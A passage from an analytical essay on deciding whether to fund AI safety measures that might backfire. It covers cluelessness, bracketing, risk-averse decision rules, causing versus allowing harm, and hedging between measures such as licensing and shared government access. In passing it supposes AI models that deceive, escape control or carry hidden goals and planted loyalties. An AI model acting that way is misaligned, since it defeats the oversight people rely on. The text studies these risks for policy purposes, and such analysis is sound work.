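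Thornley advises choosing an option that is the single best one under at least one admissible distribution. An analyst could use this test to eliminate badly designed compromises, but both the full measure and doing nothing would pass it. People can find an option that passes by using the probabilities they would give if forced to name a number. This would let the analyst choose between the full measure and doing nothing, but would not show that the other choice was wrong.

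Clifton found the argument neat but thought it gave an option only very weak support. Working for a relatively responsible AI company might be the best choice under one distribution but terrible under another that favours leaving to campaign for a pause. Clifton also doubted that we can tell which options are best under some distribution. A further doubt was whether someone with imprecise probabilities has to prefer the coin toss, because once the coin has landed, its result is again incomparable with the half-sized version.

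### Setting aside what nobody can predict

Clifton and colleagues proposed a different approach in 2025, called bracketing, in which people base decisions on the consequences they are not clueless about and set the others aside. For example, we can be fairly confident that malaria nets help the people who receive them, and our ignorance of how the nets will affect strangers in a thousand years need not override that benefit. The reason to provide the nets is then the recipients' welfare, without any claim that the total consequences are good.

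Bracketing has two main versions. The top-down version finds the largest groups of people for whom the total effect is clear and bases its verdict on those effects. The bottom-up version considers each person separately, ignores those for whom the effect is unclear, and adds up the rest. The other second-prize essay, by an author using the name Impartial Partially, defends the bottom-up version by arguing that altruistic reasons come from individual people. The essay made DiGiovanni more favourable to that version, but Aldred and Tremlett report that DiGiovanni doubted whether the best-motivated forms of bracketing would give practical guidance. A malaria donation seems to be good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and bottom-up bracketing would have to count them all. Mogensen found the essay somewhat narrow and questioned its account of who counts as the same person when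 different choices lead to different people being born.

A break-even analyst could use bracketing to justify limiting L to the lives of people alive today. That would deal with the doubt about whether a benevolent human future is better than a rogue one, but not with the doubt about efficacy. Bracketing sets aside people or places, so an analyst can't use it to ignore a harmful scenario that affects the same people as the benefit. If nobody can say whether the inspection law makes an AI catastrophe more or less likely, the law's effect is unclear for every person who would die in one. Bracketing then sets all of them aside and leaves no reason to adopt the law.

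This also explains why bracketing tends to favour causes like malaria prevention over AI safety. To support an AI measure with bracketing, the analyst would have to show that the measure helps people alive today on average, which again requires a defensible upper limit on the chance of backfire.

### Learning by acting

The remaining reply is that people can reduce their cluelessness by trying things. *The Learning Trap* (2026), an essay that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 wrote in full for the competition, tests this with simulated agents. In one simulation, the agents could try any of ten projects, about half of them harmful, or take a safe option worth nothing. Trying a project gave them noisy information about its value. Each of the 300 runs lasted 500 rounds.

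An agent with precise probabilities earned 661 on average. A second agent, with imprecise probabilities, picked at random among the options that maximality permitted and earned 670, which is not a meaningful difference. A third had the same imprecise probabilities but chose the safe option unless a project was better under every distribution. It never tried a project, so it learned nothing and earned zero. Incomparability therefore had little effect on earnings unless the agent treated it as a reason for inaction.

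According to the essay, however, this depends on feedback. In another simulation, where the agents made a single choice and never saw the result, acting on a best guess did no better than tossing a coin. The best guess was unrelated to the truth by design, so this result doesn't show that an informed guess is useless.

In a final model, an agent can stay in a familiar field, which yields 1 unit a round, or try an unfamiliar one. If the new field is good, it yields 2 units a round. If it is bad, the agent loses 50 units once and returns to the familiar field. The table shows the lowest probability of the new field being good at which trying it is worthwhile.

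| Number of rounds | Required probability that the new field is good |
|---|---|
| 10 | 84% |
| 50 | 51% |
| 100 | 34% |
| 250 | 17% |
| 500 | 9% |

An agent who can say only that this probability is between 15 and 90 percent should therefore explore if there are 500 rounds, because exploring is better under every distribution in the set. Trying something and then adapting can be better under maximality even when the agent can't tell whether a single attempt will do good.

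DiGiovanni replied with three objections. First, the cluelessness argument never recommended inaction as a default. Second, becoming aware of some new considerations is much easier than discovering every consideration that could reverse an action's sign. Third, nobody knows how many rounds there will be, so an agent can't be sure that the eventual benefits of exploring will outweigh the harm done along the way.

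For AI measures, the size of the one-off loss matters even more. The required probability falls as the game gets longer only because a mistake loses the agent 50 units regardless of length. If a mistake ended the game, the agent would lose everything it could have earned in the remaining rounds, and the new field would need about a 50 percent chance of being good whether there were 10 rounds left or 500. An agent with a range of 15 to 90 percent could then never settle the choice by this calculation. The model therefore supports trying the inspection law on a few developers, where the worst result is limited and the government can stop, but not trying a measure whose first backfire could be the catastrophe itself.

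## Whether possible harm should count for more than its expected value

Special caution seems warranted for a measure that could cause the catastrophe the first time it backfires. People who call for such caution may mean that the measure's negative tail (its improbable but very harmful effects) outweighs its likely benefits in the average, which is a claim about arithmetic. Or they may mean that harm should count for more than its probability multiplied by its size, which is a value judgement. These claims need different support. An analyst who has already included the tail in the average, and then subtracts more because the tail is frightening, counts the same harm twice unless there is a separate reason for the extra weight.

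### The room for benefit and harm

If the probability of catastrophe is p, a measure can lower it by at most p but can raise it by up to 1 − p. When p is 1 percent, the best possible measure removes 1 percentage point of risk and the worst adds 99.

A small chance of causing the catastrophe outright can therefore cancel a respectable benefit. Let e be that chance, and suppose the measure otherwise removes a fraction g of the risk. The probability of catastrophe with the measure in place is (1 − e) × p(1 − g) + e, which equals p when

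e = gp / (1 − p(1 − g))

A measure that cuts a 1 percent risk of catastrophe by a tenth lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. If the measure also has about a one in a thousand chance of causing the catastrophe, that cancels the benefit. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of risk.

| Probability of catastrophe (p) | Most a measure could remove | Most it could add | Chance of causing the catastrophe that cancels a 10 percent cut |
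|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 points | 99.9 points | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 1 point | 99 points | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5% | 5 points | 95 points | 1 in 190 |
| 20% | 20 points | 80 points | 1 in 41 |
| 50% | 50 points | 50 points | 1 in 11 |
| 90% | 90 points | 10 points | 1 in 2 |

Even a small chance of causing the catastrophe can raise the threshold a lot. For the usual example measure, a chance of 1 in 10,000 doubles p* from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, and a chance of 1 in 1,000 raises it to about 1.1 percent. An analyst who estimates only the likely effects could miss a chance of either size.

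When p is low, a measure could raise the risk by more than it could lower it, but that isn't evidence that it will raise it. Someone who thinks p is 1 percent usually thinks so because they believe AI systems are unlikely to escape control, or to do much damage if they did. That person should also think a safety experiment is unlikely to end in catastrophe, so their e should be low too. The asymmetry matters most when a measure could cause a disaster in a different way from the one it is meant to prevent. Clatterbuck gives the example of pandemic prevention, where laboratories could search for or engineer dangerous viruses in order to prepare vaccines. If natural pandemics that threaten human survival are very rare, such research can remove little risk, but it could add a great deal if the results reached the wrong people. An AI measure that might start a war has a similar problem.

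All of this is ordinary expected value. Giving harm more weight than that requires one of the arguments below.

### Aversion to bad outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed risk-weighted expected utility, a rule that gives bad outcomes extra weight. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, explains it with Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species. She is certain to see 49 new species at one nature reserve, and has an even chance of seeing 100 or none at another. The second reserve has the higher average, 50, but choosing the first seems reasonable.

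Under Buchak's rule, a gamble between a bad outcome and a good one is worth

bad + R(probability of the good outcome) × (good − bad)

where R is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as the probability does. A simple choice is R(x) = x^k. When k is 1, the rule gives ordinary expected value, and a higher k means more aversion to risk. With k at 1.5, R(1/2) is about 0.35, so the even chance of 100 species is worth only as much to Sheila as a certain 35.

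In a break-even calculation, the bad outcome is the catastrophe and the good outcome, with probability 1 − p, is its absence. With k at 2, a 5 percent risk counts as 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 percent. This makes protection more valuable, even if it might backfire. Suppose a measure has a 70 percent chance of lowering the risk from 5 to 4.5 percent and a 30 percent chance of raising it to 5.5 percent, for an overall risk of 4.8 percent. Anyone who follows Buchak's rule prefers 4.8 percent to 5 percent, because R always rises with the probability of the good outcome. For the usual example measure with a 30 percent chance of backfire, setting k to 2 lowers p* from 0.25 to about 0.125 percent.

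The effect reverses when catastrophe is likely. Survival is then a lucky result, which a risk-averse person gives less weight. When k is 2 and p is 75 percent, a small reduction in risk is worth half as much to that person as to someone who is neutral about risk.

In a paper on whether donors should split their money among several charities, James Snowden (2015) argues that risk aversion is unjustified when the aim is to help others. People who dislike risk can give up some of their own pleasure for certainty, but it is harder to justify choosing a policy to avoid risk if more strangers die under it on average.

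### Aversion to making things worse

Some people worry more about their own effect on the world than about how the world turns out. Above all, they want to avoid causing harm or wasting their money. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* calls this difference-making risk aversion.

We can model this by applying Buchak's formula to the change a measure makes instead of to the final outcome. In the example above, the measure prevents a catastrophe with a probability of 0.7 × 0.5 percent, or 0.35 percent. It causes one with a probability of 0.15 percent and makes no difference in the remaining 99.5 percent of cases. As k rises, the weight on the prevented catastrophe, 0.0035^k, shrinks quickly, while the weight on the caused catastrophe, 1 − 0.9985^k, grows.

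The next table shows what the measure is worth under each attitude, before subtracting its cost. Each value is the certain reduction in risk that someone neutral about risk would consider equally good or bad.

| k | Certain number of species worth an even chance of 100 | Value to someone averse to bad outcomes | Value to someone averse to making things worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.20 points | 0.20 points |
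| 1.1 | 47 | 0.22 points | 0.03 points |
| 1.5 | 35 | 0.29 points | −0.20 points |
| 2 | 25 | 0.38 points | −0.30 points |

A k of about 1.13 is enough to cancel the measure's value for someone averse to making things worse. This aversion also counts against measures that can't backfire. If the measure were certain to lower the risk from 5 to 4.5 percent, it would still have a 99.5 percent chance of making no difference, and with k at 1.5 its value would fall from 0.5 points to about 0.04. The philosopher Hilary Greaves made this point in an interview with 80,000 Hours, arguing that people who want to be sure of making a difference shouldn't work on preventing extinction, because the chance that their contribution decides the outcome is minuscule.

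Greaves, Thomas and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the desire to make a difference* that this attitude conflicts with true benevolence, which is a desire for the world to be better. They show that it can violate stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. If the measure in the table were free, it would dominate doing nothing, because it makes catastrophe less likely and changes nothing else, but someone with a k of 1.5 who is averse to making things worse would still refuse it.

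They also show that the attitude leads to collective defeat, in which everyone acts on it and the world ends up worse. For example, suppose 100,000 villages each face a separate 5 percent chance of disaster, and each has a different donor who could pay for the measure. If all the donors paid, they would prevent about 350 disasters and cause about 150. If they all refuse for fear of causing one, about 200 more villages are lost.

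### Doing nothing has a negative tail too

Doing nothing also risks catastrophe, though a donor who refuses treats it as a neutral starting point. In the example, inaction has a 0.35 percent chance of letting a preventable catastrophe happen, more than twice the chance that the measure causes one.

One remedy in *Better difference-making views* is to stop giving inaction this special status and potentially treat every option as a starting point for comparison. With k at 2, the measure scores −0.30 points compared with doing nothing, while doing nothing scores −0.70 points compared with the measure, so inaction looks worse.

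Caution can therefore support either adopting or rejecting a measure that might backfire. Aversion to bad outcomes can favour adopting it, while aversion to causing them favours holding back. If the aim is to make the world safer, aversion to bad outcomes fits better, because it depends only on what happens to the world.

People who favour a project tend to underestimate how it could go wrong. It is better to correct for this by adjusting q and h directly than by adding a general penalty for harm, which would apply equally to analysts who had already looked hard for harm and those who hadn't.

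### Aversion to unknown probabilities

People may also dislike a gamble because they don't know the odds. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* includes an action with an estimated 3 percent chance of saving 1,200 people and an estimated 1 percent chance of killing 1,800. If these estimates are right, the action saves a net 18 people on average, compared with 9.9 for a 99 percent chance of saving ten. But the estimates are uncertain, and if both chances were really 2 percent, the action would kill a net 12 people on average.

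A simple rule for such cases combines the best and worst expected values that the evidence allows:

α × worst + (1 − α) × best

A higher α means more aversion to ambiguity, the usual term for unknown probabilities. If a measure's net efficacy could be anything from −5 to +10 percent, the combined figure is 10 − 15α percent. With α at one half, this is 2.5 percent and p* is 0.4 percent at the usual cost. With α at 0.6, p* is 1 percent. At two thirds or above, no probability of catastrophe justifies the measure. The rule always produces a decision, unlike maximality, but its result depends on both ends of the range, as Vinding's index does.

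Inaction carries risk here too. Suppose p could be anywhere from 1 to 50 percent and a measure reliably removes a tenth of it. Someone who focuses on the worst case would count a drop from 50 to 45 percent, or 5 percentage points. Someone who focuses on the smallest difference the measure could make would count 0.1 points, because p might be only 1 percent.

Clatterbuck suggests that effects are hardest to predict when an action changes the underlying causes of events or depends on how people react to each other. The effects of giving a hospital protective equipment are fairly clear, for example, while those of changing a country's system of government are much less clear. In an openly speculative ranking of AI work, Clatterbuck rates governance and evaluations as fairly safe under every kind of risk aversion. A pause ranks lower because it might let nefarious developers get ahead, and building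 new AI agents ranks last. The 2026 security tests that reached real systems are a reason to doubt that evaluations are fairly safe, at least when testers don't isolate them properly.

### Causing harm and allowing it

Many people believe that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Most would condemn a surgeon who killed one patient to save two others with the organs, even though more people would survive. To include this belief in the calculation, we can multiply the harm that a measure causes by a factor λ greater than 1. With proportional harm, net efficacy becomes

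m = (1 − q)g − λqh

In the usual example, where the measure has a 30 percent chance of backfire, increasing λ from 1 to 2 raises p* from 0.25 to 1 percent. When λ exceeds about 2.33, no probability of catastrophe is high enough to justify the measure. Someone who considers causing harm ten times as bad as allowing it could accept at most a 9 percent chance of backfire, even if the measure were free.

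Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, discuss a related duty to avoid significant risks of harm to people who haven't consented. It would explain why a doctor may perform a risky operation on a consenting patient. They claim only that the duty fits common intuitions, not that it exists. Nobody can ask everyone in the world to consent to an AI law, so the duty might seem to forbid any law that could seriously backfire.

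But if a law lowers everybody's risk of dying in a catastrophe from 5 to 4.8 percent, each person has a selfish reason to agree to it, whereas the patient who dies in the surgeon's case gains nothing. The objection to causing harm is stronger when the people at risk are not the ones who benefit. For instance, a licensing agency that persecutes its critics harms them much more than it harms everyone else.

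It can also be unclear who caused the harm. If a researcher trains a deceptive model and it escapes, the researcher plainly helped cause the damage. If developers drop their own tests after an inspection, that was the developers' choice, and the inspectors may have done nothing wrong. An analyst who uses λ has to decide which backfires it covers. A government can't easily excuse itself by saying it merely allowed a catastrophe, because protecting the public is part of its job.

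### Harm that nobody can undo

Irreversibility is a good reason for caution, but most of its effect belongs in the expected value. If nobody can cancel the $10 billion measure, its expected net value is $190 billion against a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion, with p at 5 percent, g and h at 10 percent, and a 30 percent chance of backfire. If a government would notice a backfire and cancel the measure after a tenth of the harm had occurred, the value rises to $325 billion, so irreversibility costs $135 billion in this example. Once the analyst has included the chance to cancel, subtracting a further penalty for irreversibility would count it twice.

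A rule against irreversible steps should not apply only to the intervention, because a catastrophe is also irreversible, and so is missing the last chance to prevent one.

Buchak's rule can count against keeping an option open. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh show this with an example about the fate of two planets, but the numbers work for any gamble. Suppose a gamble has a 70 percent chance of +100 and a 30 percent chance of −100. With k at 2 it is worth −2, so a certain zero is better. Now add a 50 percent chance of being able to cancel the gamble and get zero instead. The value falls to −15.5, even though the extra option ought to help. This happens because the chance of the best result halves from 70 to 35 percent, while its weight falls even faster, from 49 to about 12 percent. Someone who follows the rule might therefore turn down a chance to cancel a risky measure without penalty, which is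 a reason to doubt the rule.

### What Rethink Priorities found

In a 2023 report for Rethink Priorities, Laura Duffy applied several kinds of risk aversion to hypothetical projects for reducing existential risk. The riskier project has a larger average benefit than the safer one, but it is less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire if it does. Duffy estimated the value of each project per $1,000, first for effects lasting 100 to 1,000 years and then for effects lasting 10,000 to 100,000 years. The time span changed the size of the results but not their signs.

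| Attitude to risk | Riskier project | Safer project |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Positive | Positive |
| Moderate aversion to making no difference or causing harm, by rank of outcome | Negative | Negative |
| The same, by size of harm | Negative | Negative |
| Mild aversion to ambiguity about the change in risk | Positive | Positive |
| Stronger aversion to ambiguity about the change in risk | Negative | Positive |
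| Moderate aversion to bad outcomes | Positive | Positive |
| The same, with stronger aversion to ambiguity | Negative | Positive |

Four of the six risk-averse weightings are negative for the riskier project and two are negative for the safer one, so one forum user overstated the results by saying that pretty much all of them were negative. Neither project is specifically about AI. The same user's notes on the cross-cause model, which does include a large AI misalignment project, give a range from −56 to +154 healthy years of life per $1,000. The sign there also depends on the kind of risk aversion.

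Someone with "moderate" aversion to making no difference would give up saving 10 people for certain to gamble on saving 1,000 only if the gamble had at least a 5 percent chance of success. Someone neutral about risk would need 1 percent. Moderate aversion corresponds to a k of about 1.5 in the power function above. Duffy explained in the comments on the Rethink Priorities model that the level came from intuition and a Twitter poll, in which about a third of the risk-averse respondents wanted a chance above 5 percent. So the level is not extreme, but a social media poll is weak evidence of which attitude people ought to have.

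In a companion report for Rethink Priorities, Duffy varied the odds in twelve imaginary projects that cost $100 million each. This time the benefits covered only the next 120 to 180 years. A project had either a 20 or a 90 percent chance of having any effect, and that effect had either a 55 or a 90 percent chance of being good. All twelve had a positive expected value.

Even slight aversion to making no difference or causing harm made every project with a 45 percent chance of backfire worse than doing nothing. Projects with a 10 percent chance of backfire did better, but their results depended on the model. When Duffy weighted outcomes by rank, some of the three plausible projects in this group had positive value and some had negative value. One fell from 188 healthy years of life per $1,000 to about 2, while the figure for malaria nets stayed near 20. When Duffy weighted harms by their size,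 all three projects stayed clearly positive.

Aversion to ambiguity penalized projects less severely. At the stronger of the two levels Duffy tested, it made a project's value negative only if the project was both unlikely to have an effect and likely to backfire if it did. A project with a 90 percent chance of an effect still had positive value even with a 45 percent chance of backfire.

Duffy assumed that a backfire from these projects would add at most as much risk as a success would remove, and often much less, and lists this among the assumptions that favour existential risk work. If the odds of success against backfire are 55 to 45, a project becomes harmful on average once a backfire is more than 1.22 times as large as a success, even without any risk aversion. For a $100 million project that would remove 0.002 percentage points of risk if it succeeded, a backfire that added only about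 0.0025 points would be enough. The assumed size of a backfire could therefore matter as much as any of the attitudes in the table.

### Pettigrew's argument about extinction

Aversion to bad outcomes supports preventing extinction if extinction is the worst possible outcome. Clatterbuck warns that it may not be, because humanity could survive for a very long time in misery, for example under an AI dictatorship. Pettigrew uses this possibility to argue that risk aversion can have a disturbing implication.

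Pettigrew's model has four possible futures. Their values are in years of extremely happy human life, and the last column shows the weight that Buchak's rule gives each future when k is 1.5.

| Future | Value | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10^11 | About 99% | About 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | 1.5% |
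| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

The long happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, so by ordinary expected value, a donation that lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000 is worth about a billion years of very happy life. With risk aversion, the happy future is weighted at less than a three-hundredth of its probability, and the miserable future at one and a half times its probability. The miserable future then counts for almost five times as much as the happy one, and making extinction slightly more likely looks better than preventing it.

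Pettigrew argues that this might apply even to people who don't mind risk themselves. In Pettigrew's example, a hiker leading seven others, all roped together, has to decide whether to attempt a dangerous climb without being able to consult them. Five of the eight would take the risk and three would not. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because people who choose for others should give extra weight to the more risk-averse. Most populations are risk-averse on the whole, so the same principle would apply to decisions about humanity's future. Pettigrew is agnostic about what follows, and hopes the argument will make people think harder about risk rather than change where they donate.

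The result no longer holds when k is below about 1.4. With k at 1.5, it also fails if the happy future is worth about three times as much as Pettigrew assumes, perhaps because art and science have value beyond the pleasure they give. Changing the probability of extinction does not affect the result.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that even someone desperate to avoid a miserable future should work directly on preventing one, for instance by making permanent totalitarianism less likely. Turning a miserable future into a happy or middling one is better than replacing it with extinction, whatever one's attitude to risk. They add that humanity would not die out voluntarily, and that the realistic causes of extinction, such as war or uncontrolled AI, would also make a miserable future more likely.

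They also reject the idea that we should adopt other people's attitudes to risk. They argue that a duty to avoid harming people without their consent explains the hiking case just as well, and that our choices affect which people will exist and how they feel about risk. In one example, a child born now would have an uncertain life and grow up to hate risk, while a different child born later would have a predictable life and grow up to love it. Whichever child the parents have, adopting that child's attitude to risk would imply that they should have had the other. A commenter on *Longtermism, risk, and extinction*, the forum version of Pettigrew's argument, adds that someone who cares only about total happiness has no intrinsic reason to respect other people's preferences about risk.

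Pettigrew's argument would make L, the loss from extinction, negative in a break-even calculation, so a measure that prevented extinction would do harm and one that backfired would do good. An analyst who uses Buchak's rule to give extra weight to the worst outcomes therefore has to say which futures L covers. If L covers only the lives of people alive today, as in Jones's baseline, the calculation leaves out the billion years of misery, and aversion to bad outcomes again favours preventing the catastrophe.

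## Choosing among several measures of uncertain sign

A funder who can pay for several measures may be able to combine them so that one helps in scenarios where another does harm. The break-even calculation then applies to the combination. For each scenario, the analyst multiplies each measure's effect by its share of the budget, adds the results, and uses the total in place of net efficacy, m.

### A mixture that helps when neither measure is safe alone

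Suppose measure A cuts the risk of catastrophe by 4 percent in one scenario but raises it by 2 percent in another. Measure B raises the risk by 1 percent in the first scenario and cuts it by 3 percent in the second. Either measure could use the whole budget, the usual one ten-thousandth of the loss, and nobody can say how likely each scenario is. The existing risk is assumed to be the same in both scenarios, and a plus sign in the table means a reduction in risk.

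| Spending | First scenario | Second scenario | p* in the first | p* in the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | +4% | −2% | 0.25% | none |
| All on B | −1% | +3% | none | 0.33% |
| Half on each | +1.5% | +0.5% | 0.67% | 2% |
| 40% on A, 60% on B | +1% | +1% | 1% | 1% |

Neither measure alone helps in both scenarios, but the even split does, as does any split that gives A between 20 and 60 percent of the money. Anyone who puts p above 2 percent should consider the even split worth its cost, whatever probabilities they give the scenarios.

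The mixture can't do better on average than the best single measure, because its expected effect always lies between those of its parts. If the first scenario has a 70 percent probability, A removes 2.2 percent of the risk on average, B removes 0.2 percent and the even split 1.2 percent. Hedging matches the best single measure only when the scenarios are equally likely, since every option in the table then removes 1 percent on average. Tossing a coin between A and B would have the same expected effect in each scenario as the even split, but would put only one of the measures in place.

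The mixture works only if both measures can be carried out in part. A government can't ratify half a treaty, for example. If B achieves nothing until it is fully funded, the even split produces only half of A's effects, or +2 and −1 percent. The effects of the two measures must also add together. If A and B interfere with each other and remove 1 percent less of the risk than expected, the even split gives +0.5 and −0.5 percent.

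*Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty* (St Jules, 2020) makes similar simplifying assumptions, including that each extra dollar achieves as much as the last. (Diminishing returns are a separate reason to spread money, because a mixture can then have a higher expected effect than any single measure.) The essay's example combines programmes for people in poverty, farmed animals and wild animals. Each programme might do harm overall. For instance, saving lives might increase meat consumption. But a budget split in the ratio 1 to 4 to 5 benefits all three groups even in the worst case.

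In a 2025 comment, Nicolas Mace pointed out a limit to this argument. If the effects on the three groups can be added, such a mixture exists only if one of its parts is beneficial even in its own worst case, and a donor could fund that part alone. St Jules agreed, but replied that hedging can achieve more when the effects are linked. For example, two measures might each have an effect between −1 and +2, but their effects might always add up to 1. A and B are linked in a similar way, because each does harm only where the other helps. If the analyst can't rule out a third scenario in which both do harm, no mixture of the two is certain to avoid harm.

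### Measures that fail together

Spreading money over many measures gives no such protection if they all backfire in the same scenario. If measure C removes 3 percent of the risk in the first scenario and adds 1 percent in the second, every mixture of A and C adds between 1 and 2 percent in the second.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine this problem for AI safety techniques. Suppose ten techniques each have a 10 percent chance of failing, and a disaster requires all ten to fail. The chance of disaster is 1 in 10 billion if the failures are independent, but 10 percent if the techniques always fail together. After comparing seven techniques and seven general ways they might fail, Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that the techniques share many weaknesses. They therefore think researchers should often prefer a technique with different weaknesses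 over a more reliable one that fails when the others do.

Their calculation concerns techniques that can fail but not backfire. Independence helps less when measures can backfire. Suppose ten measures each have a 30 percent chance of backfiring, and each would do as much harm by backfiring as good by working. The chance that more backfire than help is about 5 percent if they are independent, compared with 30 percent if they succeed or fail together. But if the true chance of backfire is 60 percent for each, spreading money across independent measures raises the chance of overall harm from 60 to 63 percent. Independent measures protect a funder against bad luck when the odds are favourable, but protecting against a wrong estimate of the odds requires measures that do well in opposite circumstances.

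### Loss of control and concentration of power

In a November 2025 discussion with Helen Toner on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rob Wiblin said that many obvious ways to prevent a loss of control over AI make the concentration of power worse, and vice versa. He thought people had put too little effort into finding policies that reduce both dangers, or reduce one without increasing the other.

Two opposed measures taken together may or may not be such a policy. The table uses invented figures for three measures. The first, licensing, lowers the risk of losing control from 10 to 9 percent but leaves a few companies with more power. The second gives several branches of government access to the best AI systems, which the researcher Rose Hadshar favours in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. The third lets anyone download and run the most powerful models.

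| Measure | Change in risk of losing control | Change in risk of lasting dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | −1 point | +0.4 points |
| Shared government access | +0.2 points | −0.6 points |
| Licensing and shared access | −0.8 points | −0.2 points |
| Open release | +1 point | −0.4 points |
| Licensing and open release | 0 | 0 |

Licensing and shared access hedge each other because each removes more of its target danger than the other adds. Licensing and open release cancel out because they push the number of groups that control advanced AI in opposite directions, and the public pays for both.

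Measures can be worth combining even when equal funding doesn't lower both dangers, because a different split might. A suitable split exists if the product of the two benefits is larger than the product of the two harms. To see why, let a be A's benefit and a′ its harm, let b and b′ be the same for B, and let A's share of the money be w. The mixture helps in both cases when

wa > (1 − w)b′ and (1 − w)b > wa′

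Rearranging gives b′/a < w/(1 − w) < b/a′, which some share w can satisfy only if ab > a′b′. In the first example, ab is 12 and a′b′ is 2, so the condition holds for A and B. If each measure instead had a benefit of 2 and a harm of 3, every split would do harm in at least one scenario, and the even split would do harm in both.

The licensing hedge is most useful to people who disagree about which danger is worse. Someone who considers dictatorship five times as bad as losing control should reject licensing alone, and someone with the opposite view should reject shared access alone. Both should accept the pair if it is cheap enough. If everyone considered the two outcomes equally bad, each measure would be beneficial on its own, so nobody would need the hedge.

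Estimates of the probability of a loss of control also vary, and Wiblin's range runs from 0.1 to 50 percent. At 0.1 percent, licensing that removes a tenth of the risk lowers it by only 0.01 percentage points. If shared access still adds 0.2 points, the pair no longer reduces both dangers. But if shared access instead raises the existing risk by a fiftieth, the pair reduces both dangers across the whole range. A hedge meant for people with very different estimates of p therefore works best when its harm is proportional to the existing risk.

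A measure that reduces both dangers by itself is better still. Wiblin gives the example of research on detecting hidden goals in AI models, which might find both accidental goals and secret loyalties that somebody planted to seize power. Toner suggests more openness from AI companies, more technical expertise in government, stronger defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons, and more basic research into how AI systems work.

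Wiblin thinks most technical safety research either reduces both dangers or reduces one without worsening the other. That is probably too optimistic, given Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's argument that many alignment techniques make AI more useful to a would-be dictator. Toner is more pessimistic about the overall problem and doubts that either concentrating AI or spreading it as widely as possible will work. If concentration proves necessary, she wants its supporters to plan in advance how to reverse it.

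### Four rules for choosing

When no option is best in every scenario, the choice depends on the decision rule. The next table applies four rules to A and B. The expected effect assumes a 70 percent probability for the first scenario. Regret is how far an option falls short of the best single measure in a given scenario. The last column shows the share of all possible probabilities for the first scenario, from 0 to 100 percent, at which the option removes at least 0.2 percent of the risk. That is enough to repay the usual cost when p is 5 percent.

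| Option | Expected effect | Worst effect | Largest regret | Good enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | +2.2% | −2% | 5 | 63% |
| All on B | +0.2% | −1% | 5 | 70% |
| Half on each | +1.2% | +0.5% | 2.5 | 100% |
| 40% on A, 60% on B | +1% | +1% | 3 | 100% |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0% |

Choosing the measure with the highest expected effect means choosing A. This makes the best use of the money if the 70 percent probability is right, but if the probability is below 50 percent, B is the best choice. A also does harm in the second scenario. An analyst can use this rule only with a defensible probability.

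A funder who picks the option with the best worst case will choose the 40/60 split. This requires no probabilities, but the funder gives up more than half of A's expected effect. The decision also depends entirely on the most pessimistic scenario. If the analyst adds a scenario in which A and B both do harm, a funder following this rule will do nothing, however unlikely that scenario is.

Minimizing the largest regret favours the even split, which falls 2.5 percentage points short in each scenario. But regret depends on which other options are available. Suppose someone proposes a reckless measure that removes 9 percent of the risk in the first scenario and adds 8 percent in the second. The rule rejects this measure because it has the largest regret of all. However, the measure also raises the best available result in the first scenario, so the even split's largest regret rises to 7.5 while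 A's stays at 5. Adding an option that the rule rejects has therefore changed its choice from the even split to A.

Robust satisficing means choosing an option that is good enough in as many circumstances as possible. In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) propose it as an alternative to maximizing expected value when uncertainty is severe. Both mixtures in the table pass at every probability, so the rule permits either.

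Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, compare the rule to an election in which each probability distribution is a voter who approves every acceptable option. An older rule gives each distribution one vote for its favourite, so similar policies can split the vote. If 60 percent of voters prefer a tax combined with a subsidy and 40 percent prefer a tax alone, the combination wins. But if there are two versions of the combination, each may get only 30 percent, and the tax alone wins with 40 percent. The one-vote rule also never favours a mixture of A and B, because at any probability other than 50 percent, either A alone or B alone is better.

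Researchers at the RAND Corporation, who developed a well-known version of robust satisficing, usually define "good enough" as having a small regret. They want decision-makers to avoid choices that will look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed standard, partly because adding an option can't change which of the others meet it. They also argue that an outcome can be catastrophic even if nothing better was available.

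Li Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* illustrates that last point. It uses regret to choose how an AI developer should divide its computing power, under 13 assumptions about how safety research works. In the ten cases where safety research doesn't also make AI more capable, the chosen rule's risk of catastrophe is within 0.28 percentage points of the best comparable rule's. Yet in the main version of the model, the rule chosen at the smallest budget leaves a 99 percent risk of catastrophe if the danger continues after the period of rapid progress, and its regret is low because the alternatives are nearly as bad.

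A break-even calculation sets a fixed standard, but the result depends heavily on what that standard is. If p is 1 percent, an option has to remove 1 percent of the risk to repay its cost, and only the 40/60 split does so at every probability. If p is 0.5 percent, an option has to remove 2 percent of the risk, and no mixture of A and B can do so at every probability. A then passes at more probabilities than B or either listed mixture, but still fails at two thirds of them.

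Counting the share of probabilities at which an option passes also seems to bring back the precise beliefs that the rule was meant to avoid. Someone who considered every probability from 0 to 100 percent equally likely would in effect give the first scenario a 50 percent chance, and could simply maximize expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest replying that the distributions describe vague beliefs and that none of them has to be the correct one. They admit that this reply is much weaker when the analyst counts scenarios, because exactly one scenario is true.

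### Guaranteeing both safety and speed

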